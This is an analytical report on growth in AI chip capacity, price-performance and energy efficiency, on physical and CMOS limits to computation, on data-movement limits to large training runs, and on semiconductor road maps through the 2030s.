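Together, the price data and the capacity estimate imply that buyers increased their spending by about 70% a year, although the price data run from 2023 to 2025 and the capacity estimate runs from 2024 into 2026. Epoch AI's price study also lists spending, which adds up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 63%, so the implied figure is about right.

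The same data show that money and better chips took turns:

| Change on the year before | Spending | Performance per dollar | Capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 buyers spent three times as much on chips as they had the year before, though the chips were little better value. In 2025 improvements in the chips added more to growth in capacity than the extra spending did. The computing capacity bought grew quickly in both years, but it would only have doubled in 2024 if spending had grown as slowly as it did in 2025. A period of little improvement in chips therefore matters much more when budgets aren't rising fast enough to make up for it.

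If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases tenfold in two and a half years. The same increase takes 5.8 years if spending stays constant and better chips add 49% a year. The interval around the 49% estimate gives a range of about four and a half to seven and a half years.

### What peak figures leave out

All these figures use speeds from specification sheets, and a chip's rated speed depends on which number format the analyst chooses. In Epoch AI's price study, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100. At the $43,000 price that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for the GB300, this implies nearly four times the H100's performance, but the GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The difference comes from 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia designed the GB300 to handle three times as fast as 8-bit ones. Developers who can't use 4-bit numbers get a much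 smaller improvement. If 8-bit speed were the measure throughout, price-performance would have risen about 2.1-fold between early 2023 and late 2025 instead of 2.5-fold.

Sellers' profits distort the comparison too. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in the study, partly because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay and Google's at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. The average can therefore improve without any engineering progress. At these prices, moving a tenth of buyers' spending in the last quarter of 2025 from GB300s to TPU v6e chips would have raised average performance per dollar by about 15%.

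Export controls have the opposite effect. To comply with US rules, Nvidia made the H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for 10% of all spending in 2024 but had dropped out of the figures by the end of 2025, and its disappearance raised the average slightly.

### Measuring inference directly

Operations per second are an especially poor guide to inference performance, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much work of a given kind each chip could do, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The results differ greatly from the specification sheets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are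 Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads Epoch AI modelled, ten times the advantage its 8-bit speed suggests.

Some of that comes from how the chips are connected. Nvidia sells the same Blackwell silicon in racks that closely link 72 chips and in servers that link eight. Each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a chip in the smaller one, because a large model has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers can repeat this gain only by linking even larger groups.

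A machine's capacity also depends on how long its users will wait. Nexithon Technologies cites a November 2026 test of a 72-chip Rubin system by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens a second, but each user received only about 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, but the total was only 804. The same hardware therefore had about 60 times as much capacity under the heavier load. Any index of inference capacity has to specify a workload and an acceptable speed, and an old chip can score very badly if it reaches that speed only when serving a few users.

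In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with the chip sales data and estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate is a calculation, not a measurement of the world's token output. But it is easy to believe that capacity for agents grew faster, since chip designers have put much of their recent effort into memory and connections. For companies that run agents, supply has been growing considerably faster than the usual figures show. Training gains less from better memory and connections because it keeps the arithmetic units busier.

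Better use of the same chips can add to the gain. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran a large language model for eight hours on a server with eight Blackwell chips, using recorded sessions of agents writing software. Output per chip rose 3.7-fold when they added shared storage for text the model had already processed, because 60% of the work of reading text had repeated earlier work. That gain is larger than the 2.5-fold difference in 8-bit speed between an H100 and a GB300. However, both companies have an interest in a good result, and the gain would be smaller for short conversations with little text to reuse.

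Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London have begun to run similar tests. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes their set of agent tasks, which runs on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on newer designs from Cerebras and Tenstorrent. The researchers found that the cheapest chip for a job is rarely the fastest. A single price-performance figure for all AI work is therefore bound to be wrong for many buyers.

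### Supercomputers for science

The record for scientific machines is much longer and is based on measured speeds. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November. Owners submit the speed their machines reach on LINPACK, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers.

| List | All 500 machines, FLOP/s | Fastest machine, FLOP/s |
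|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| June 2013 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| June 2025 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The combined speed grew by about 84% a year over the first twenty years and 41% a year over the next twelve. On the November 2025 list, El Capitan in California was still the fastest, at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and JUPITER had become the fourth machine to reach 10¹⁸.

The performance of AI supercomputers has grown far faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 of them from 2019 to 2025. It reports that their performance doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. Performance per dollar and per watt therefore improved by only about 25% a year (2.5 divided by 2), though this figure is approximate because the doubling times are rounded.

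Scientific supercomputers have done no worse by that measure. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine of June 2013, cost about $390 million. El Capitan, a later leader, is 51 times as fast and cost about $600 million, roughly one and a half times as much. The leading AI machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion. Governments have not raised their scientific computing budgets nearly as much as AI companies have raised their spending, which probably explains most of the gap in growth between scientific and AI machines.

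The list is a poor record of the world's total computing power because owners choose whether to take part. Colossus, for example, did not appear on the June 2025 list. Scientists also can't tell from a machine's rank how fast a particular program will run. In 2025 El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK but only 1.7 × 10¹⁶, or 1% of that, on HPCG, a test that, like many simulations, mostly moves data in and out of memory. It reached 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times its LINPACK speed, on a third test, in which it first solved the equations roughly using numbers with fewer bits and then corrected the answer in steps until it was accurate to 64 bits.

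### 64-bit arithmetic on AI chips

Scientific computing used to benefit from every new generation of AI chips because each was also faster at 64-bit arithmetic, but recent ones have been slower. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its matrix units, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers. A B200 can do about 40 trillion, and a B300 little more than 1 trillion.

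Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up much more chip area than circuits for shorter formats. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a common 8-bit format has 4, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about (53/4)², or 175, times as much area. AI companies buy most of the chips and have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia gave the space to short formats.

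Scientists can get some of the lost speed back by building long numbers out of short ones. Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published a method for this in 2012, now known as the Ozaki scheme. To multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), a program

1. cuts every 64-bit number into slices of a few digits each, which gives several matrices of short numbers;
2. multiplies the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other on the chip's fast low-precision units, choosing the slices short enough that no rounding errors occur;
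3. shifts each result to its proper place and adds them all up.

It works like long multiplication on paper. An 8-bit integer can hold about seven useful binary digits plus a sign, so a 53-digit number needs eight slices. Multiplying every pair of slices would take 64 multiplications, but the program can skip those that affect only the last, negligible digits, which leaves 36. An H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 55 trillion 64-bit operations by this method. That is slightly slower than the chip's own 64-bit circuits, so the method is of little use there, but it is far more useful on a chip with slow 64-bit circuits and fast 8-bit integer ones.

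Tests support this arithmetic. In *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit*, Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2024) used the scheme on Nvidia's consumer graphics chips, which have very slow 64-bit units, to run a simulation of quantum circuits more than four times as fast without losing accuracy. A newer version needs only about 15 multiplications, because it works with the remainders left after dividing by a set of small numbers and reconstructs the full answer from them. In *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines*, Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2025) tested this version on a GH200, which has the same generation of processor as the H100. It multiplied large matrices 1.4 times as fast as the native 64-bit units did, with 43% better power efficiency.

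Nvidia now relies on emulation in its ratings. It rates the Rubin chip at 33 trillion native 64-bit operations per second, about the same as an H100 without its matrix units, and at 200 trillion for matrix multiplication with emulation.

How much this helps depends on the program. Chemistry and materials simulations often multiply large matrices and could gain a lot. But if the numbers in a matrix differ enormously in size, the scheme needs more slices to stay accurate, which slows it down. Climate models do little matrix multiplication and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so emulation helps them very little. They can gain more by using shorter numbers where accuracy allows. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved most of its atmospheric model from 64 to 32 bits in 2021, which cut computing time by about 40% and kept forecasts as good as before.

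### Extending the trend lines

If new AI capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will be buying about 98 times as much each year in five years. On the current split, better chips would supply a factor of 7 and higher spending a factor of 13. Annual spending on the chips alone would then rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about $2.6 trillion. If spending stayed flat, the capacity bought each year would grow 7-fold over the same five years, or between 5-fold and 13-fold given the uncertainty in price-performance. The record can't be used to predict which of these will happen, because spending grew in every year it covers.

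A trend line is still a reasonable guide for a year or two ahead, since the next generation of chips already exists and buyers have ordered many of them. Over longer periods, the growth rate itself may change. The statistical interval around a growth rate does not account for that risk, because it measures only how much the data scatter around a line the analyst has assumed to be straight.

The TOP500 list of supercomputers shows how large the error from extending a trend can be. By June 2013, the list covered twenty years, far longer than any data series on AI chips does today, and the combined speed of the listed machines had risen by a factor of 200,000. Extending that trend to June 2025 would have given about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 24 times the combined speed of the machines on the June 2025 list.

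## What physics allows

Physics can set some limits on improvement, which past growth rates can't do. The limits that apply to every possible computer are so distant that they hardly matter in practice, but those that researchers have worked out for silicon chips are much closer.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always costs energy. Imagine a memory cell that consists of a box with a single gas molecule in it. The molecule is in the left half if the cell stores a 0 and in the right half if it stores a 1. To reset the cell to 0, a machine removes the wall between the halves and slides in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and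 V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume falls by half gives

work = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature,

and all of it ends up as heat. A cleverer machine can't do better. Resetting the cell halves the number of states it could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings have to gain at least that much. Experiments have since confirmed the principle, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a proposal for future communication networks.

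The bound applies only where information is lost. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average and must give off at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so it has no minimum. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which describes a chip for robots, gives the general rule that a step must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit of the old state that the new state doesn't determine. Reversible logic discards no information, so it could in principle avoid this minimum.

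Cooling the computer lowers the bound but saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly as much energy to pump the heat out as the colder computer saved.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 250 million bits at the bound. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the bound at 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule and warns against comparing that directly with FLOP, since a single FLOP involves many bit operations. But even if each FLOP had to erase 10,000 bits, the H100 would use 25,000 times the minimum energy.

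### How fast matter can compute

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E (measured from its lowest possible energy) needs at least

t = h ÷ 4E

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. *Spacetime foam* (2008) repeats the proof in a few lines. A quantum state is a sum of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only when these oscillations cancel out in the overlap between the two. With a given average energy, they can't cancel any sooner than h ÷ 4E, so a computer can take at most 4E ÷ h steps per second.

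In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this formula to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laptop has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and it puts all of its energy, mc² or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, into computing. The formula then allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, on about 10³¹ bits. By comparison, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can together do about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

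Nobody could build such a machine. Its matter would be at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compared it to "a small piece of the Big Bang". Ordinary electronics also run far below the quantum speed limit. A switch with only Landauer's 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules available could change state in 58 femtoseconds (58 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), while one tick of an H100's clock lasts more than 9,000 times as long. A reliable switch needs more energy, so the quantum limit would allow it to change state even faster.

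### The ceiling for silicon

Almost all computers today use a silicon transistor technology called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that CMOS processors could deliver. They considered 4-bit operations, which need the least energy, and examined the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage.

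A transistor can't work at Landauer's minimum because heat makes its charge fluctuate. The chance that a random fluctuation pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when the barrier is kT ln 2. Reducing it to one in 10¹⁸ takes a barrier about 60 times as high, and a chip with tens of billions of transistors needs roughly that reliability. Ho and colleagues allowed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They based the number of switches on a very compact 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips also need control circuits, so their range runs from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

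Wires lose energy because every signal has to charge them up. The loss per operation is

capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage².

Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the capacitance of a metre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The researchers assumed at least one wire for each transistor that switches.

| Quantity | Range assumed at the limit | Middle value |
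|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

With the middle values (geometric means), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows a little under 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

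Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the total because modern transistors leak very little, though leakage once looked like a serious problem. Manufacturers now use transistors with a raised fin that the gate surrounds on three sides. At the leakage rate calculated for these gates, all the transistors in an H100 together would leak about a hundredth of a watt. At the rate for the flat transistors of earlier chips, they would leak about 520 watts, which is most of the chip's power.

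They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and found a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is about half the estimate from the middle values of the ranges, because if either the transistors or the wires use a lot of energy, that use dominates the total. An operation at this ceiling would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

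To compare the ceiling with the H100, the researchers assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. This puts the ceiling for 16-bit operations at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieved. In their summary of the work, Ho and colleagues gave a range of 50 to 1,000 times. That range covers roughly one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, so under the model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true ceiling lies outside it.

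### Chips of 2026 against the ceiling

Nvidia's Rubin chip is three or four years newer than the chips in that comparison. Nvidia rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Sharma gives its power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The table applies the 2023 ceiling at each precision.

| Precision | Ceiling, per joule | H100, per joule | Rubin, per joule | Room left above Rubin |
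|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 130 to 170× |
| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 120 to 150× |
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | no 4-bit units | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 to 310× |

Nvidia's headline figures make the recent gains look larger than they are. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compared 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second for Rubin with 10 × 10¹⁵ for its predecessor, Blackwell. The Rubin figure includes operations that the chip skips because a number is zero, and Rubin also draws about twice as much power. Rubin does 1.5 to 1.9 times as many operations per joule as Blackwell if we exclude the skipped ones.

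The ceiling may assume too low a voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that voltage has effectively stopped falling. Ho and colleagues cite one analysis that found a practical minimum of 0.5 volts. Using that voltage in the middle-value calculation raises the total energy per operation 2.6-fold. The 2026 paper also estimates that a digital multiply-and-add takes thousands of switching events. If that is true even at 4 bits, the number of switches is near the top of the assumed range and the ceiling could be up to ten times lower.

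A bigger omission is the energy used to fetch data from a chip's main memory, now about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. The model covers only the wires near the arithmetic units. With today's memory, fetching one 4-bit number would use as much energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling. A chip could get near the ceiling only if memory improved enormously or programs reused each number tens of thousands of times.

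The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. If energy rose in proportion to the number of bits, as it does when a chip moves data, rather than to the square of that number, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 840 times the H100's efficiency.

Katti and colleagues give a much higher minimum energy for CMOS, about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, and cite Ho and colleagues as one of their sources. But Ho and colleagues' 2023 estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. Rubin already uses about 50 to 65 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so 100 can't be a general minimum.

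### How long the room would last

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an improvement of R times takes ln R ÷ ln g years. The current growth rate is somewhere between Epoch AI's two figures, 29% and 40%, and 34% is about halfway between them. Counting from 2023:

| Room for improvement | At 29% a year | At 34% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 15 years | 13 years | 12 years |
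| 200× | 21 years | 18 years | 16 years |
| 1,000× | 27 years | 24 years | 21 years |

The two growth rates probably come from different studies. The higher one comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every two years. The lower one matches an older result, cited by Ho and colleagues, for 32-bit arithmetic on graphics chips.

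The latest chips don't show which rate is right, because their efficiency has grown at different rates at different precisions. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, efficiency rose by 28 to 36% a year at 8 bits but only 6 to 12% a year at 16 bits. Meta's MTIA chip did 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule in 2024, about as many as Rubin does. At the 8-bit rate, the remaining room for improvement over Rubin would be used up in 16 to 20 years.

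### What the ceiling means for very large jobs

The upper end of Bostrom's range for simulating all human experience was 10³⁶ operations. At the CMOS ceiling, with 4-bit numbers, they would take

10³⁶ ÷ (4.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ joules.

The world's energy supply exceeded 6 × 10²⁰ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), so the job would take about a third of a year's supply. If the simulation needed 16-bit numbers, it would take five to six years' supply, or about 1,200 years' supply on H100s. The lower end of Bostrom's range, 10³³ operations, would need a thousandth as much in each case. These figures leave out cooling and the losses in generating electricity.

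AI training is far from any such limit. Ho and colleagues calculated that a year of the world's energy could power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations at the efficiency ceiling, billions of times as many as GPT-4's training took.

Efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if manufacturers gave the chips away, computing would become only about 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in cost would require better efficiency or cheaper electricity.

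### Removing heat

A chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat, so

operations per second = heat removed per second × operations per joule.

An H100's processor die covers about 8 square centimetres, and the chip draws 700 watts. That is up to 86 watts per square centimetre, about ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Heat is one reason engineers can't simply stack many layers of processors to shorten the wires between them, because ten layers would produce ten times as much heat under the same surface.

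Once the heat has left the chip, removing it is mainly a plumbing problem. A liquid picks up the heat in metal plates and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The 72 chips in a Rubin rack produce about 144 kilowatts of heat. Carrying that away takes about 3.4 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, or 12 cubic metres of air a second for the same warming. Nvidia designed the rack to take in water at 45°C, which is usually warm enough to give up its heat to outdoor air without refrigeration.

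Better cooling can't add much more efficiency. According to Nvidia, a site with Blackwell systems uses about 1.25 times as much power as its computing equipment alone, so cooling that used no energy would save at most a fifth. GPUs use only part of the remaining power, because the computing equipment also includes conventional processors and network switches. A December 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at about 40% of a site's power. Eliminating all other power use would make a site 2.5 times as efficient, but that gain could be made only once.

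The planet as a whole also has to get rid of the heat that computing produces. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year by combining the CMOS ceiling with 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off. That 1% is about 80 times the energy people now use. If it came from a source like nuclear fusion, it would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The model's range for the cap is 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹, and most of the spread comes from the energy supply, not the chips.

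### Signal delay and the largest training runs

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock. Every exchange between distant chips therefore takes many ticks, and switches and software add more delay. These delays hardly affect jobs that divide into independent pieces, but they matter more when training a single model, which is a long sequence of dependent steps.

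In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, work back through them to calculate how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. The next step can't start until the update is complete, and within a step the layers have to be computed one after another. By a common rule, a model needs 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a larger model needs more steps if the batch size stays the same. Each step then has to be shorter for training to finish in the same time. In a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, each step can take 1.7 seconds if the run uses 10²⁶ operations, but only 0.12 seconds if it uses 2 × 10²⁸.

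Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled what happens as these steps get shorter. More chips have to share each step, so each chip does less arithmetic but exchanges nearly as much data. They assumed H100s in servers of eight, with much slower links between servers than within them, and searched for the best way to divide the work. Each chip kept at least 80% of the useful speed it could sustain by itself in training runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, but fell below that in larger runs.

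At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, the delays become an absolute barrier. In a model with 100 layers, each step includes 400 large multiplications that have to follow one another, and the researchers allowed 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay for each. The limit follows directly:

1. A step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months has room for 2.2 billion such steps, which process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
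3. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
4. Training takes 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Extra chips can't raise this limit, but larger batches, fewer layers or shorter delays can, and each counts as its square. Doubling the batch size would allow four times as many operations. The model's results for the point where chips start to fall idle show how much depends on these assumptions:

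| Assumption | Largest efficient run, in operations |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Every chip linked at the speed used inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Original hardware, but batches grow faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10³³ |

The last row uses a relationship that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported between batch size and training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered it rather optimistic. Beyond some batch size, extra text adds little to what the model learns in a step, and nobody has shown what that size is at this scale.

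Hardware has already moved past the baseline. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that the company's fast links joined eight chips in the H100's generation and join 72 in Blackwell. That probably puts the practical limit between the first and third rows of the table. Between these groups of chips, the balance of network speed to arithmetic speed has hardly changed, because Rubin's network connection is 4.5 times as fast as the one in the 2024 model and its 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast.

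Training methods have also changed. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can write trial answers at the same time with little communication, although the updates must still happen one after another. Developers could also spread training over several sites. Epoch AI has illustrated a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which is short compared with a 1.7-second training step but four times as long as the shortest possible step.

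The milder limit, 2 × 10²⁸ operations, could matter fairly soon. At 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, a quarter of that limit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in the same time. But no developer has to use a whole site for one model, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The absolute barrier is much further off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

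### Why a ceiling gives no date

The dates that follow from the CMOS ceiling assume that efficiency rises steadily until chips reach it. Past improvements have often ended well before any fundamental limit. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but leakage slowed the fall in voltages at around 1 volt. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, when chips were even further from the ceiling than they are now. The ceiling is also uncertain. If efficiency grows 34% a year, a fivefold error in the ceiling moves the date by five and a half years.

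Computing could keep growing even if efficiency reached its ceiling. Companies could double their capacity by installing twice as many chips, but they would need twice as much electricity to run them.

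## What chipmakers' road maps and engineering models project

Chipmakers publish road maps that list future process nodes, when each is due and what it should offer. TSMC's road map runs to 2029 and describes nodes that chip designers are already preparing to use. Imec, a Belgian institute that develops manufacturing methods with TSMC, Intel, ASML and others, publishes one that runs to 2041.

Both name their nodes after a nominal size. N2 stands for 2 nanometres and A14 for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres, but no part of the transistor is that size. On an N2 chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* in the newsletter alwaysbecurious (2026).

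### New kinds of transistor

A transistor's gate switches the current through a channel on or off, and the shorter the channel, the harder it is to stop current from leaking. In the newest transistors, called gate-all-around, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets instead of a fin, and the gate surrounds each sheet. Designers can choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power. TSMC adopted this design for N2, which it says is 10 to 15% faster than its 3-nanometre predecessor at the same power, or uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

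The next change is backside power delivery, in which the manufacturer thins the wafer from behind and puts the power lines there. In conventional chips, electricity reaches the transistors from above through 15 or more layers of metal, which wastes energy and takes up space that signal wires need. Intel began producing chips with backside power in 2025. TSMC will follow with its A16 node, which it has claimed will be 8 to 10% faster than an improved version of N2, or use 15 to 20% less power. Chipmakers can move the power lines only once, though imec expects some signal wires to move to the back later.

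After that, engineers plan to stack the transistors themselves. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, n and p, which now sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. In Intel's experiments this made logic circuits 30 to 50% smaller, and TSMC has made CFET memory cells about 30% smaller than the gate-all-around equivalent, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports. Imec considers building both layers on one wafer the quickest approach, but manufacturers could also make them separately and bond them.

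CFETs are still far from production, and no manufacturer has announced a production date for them. TSMC has shown a ring oscillator, a simple test circuit, with about a thousand transistors, while an AI chip has more than a hundred billion. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial CFETs would have to wait for the A5 node in 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 快科技. IBM is more optimistic about its own stacked design, Nanostack, which it announced in June 2026, saying that production could begin in as little as five years. IBM also expects the design to allow at least another decade of scaling, according to Chen (2026) in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*.

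Further ahead, imec wants to replace the silicon channel with a material only a few atoms thick, such as tungsten disulfide. A gate can shut off a channel this thin even when it is very short. Imec expects to use these two-dimensional materials from about the A2 node, in 2041. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC reported making n- and p-type transistors of this kind on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, with gates 28 nanometres long and a spacing of 50 nanometres. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of them worked. That is a good result for a laboratory, but if failures are independent, a circuit of 100 such transistors would have only a 0.2% chance of working.

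Researchers have gone further in building working circuits from carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon rolled into tubes. In 2019 a team at MIT built a simple microprocessor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Manufacturers would still have to place billions of tubes accurately and remove almost all those that always conduct. Imec's planned sequence of transistors doesn't include nanotubes.

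### What the next nodes offer

TSMC's plans for the next three years consist of small steps:

| Node | Volume production | What TSMC claims |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | first gate-all-around node |
| A16 | 2027 | first node with backside power |
| A14 | 2028 | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N2, and about 1.2 times as dense |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than improved N2, and 2–3% denser |
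| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with backside power |

The A14 ranges come from SemiWiki; TSMC (2025) gave only the upper ends when it announced the node. In October 2026, TSMC confirmed that it would begin trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

About two and a half years separate N2 from A14. If transistor density still doubled every two years, it would rise 2.4-fold in that time, but TSMC promises 1.2-fold, or about 8% a year. The promised 25 to 30% cut in power for the same work would allow 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule, a gain of 12 to 15% a year. AI chips have been improving by 29 to 40% a year, so better manufacturing would supply only a third to a half of that improvement, and the rest would have to come from chip design.

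These gains will also take years to reach AI chips. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, and Nvidia's first AI chip on that process, Rubin, shipped in 2026. With the same four-year delay, A14 would appear in Nvidia's products around 2032, although strong demand may shorten the wait.

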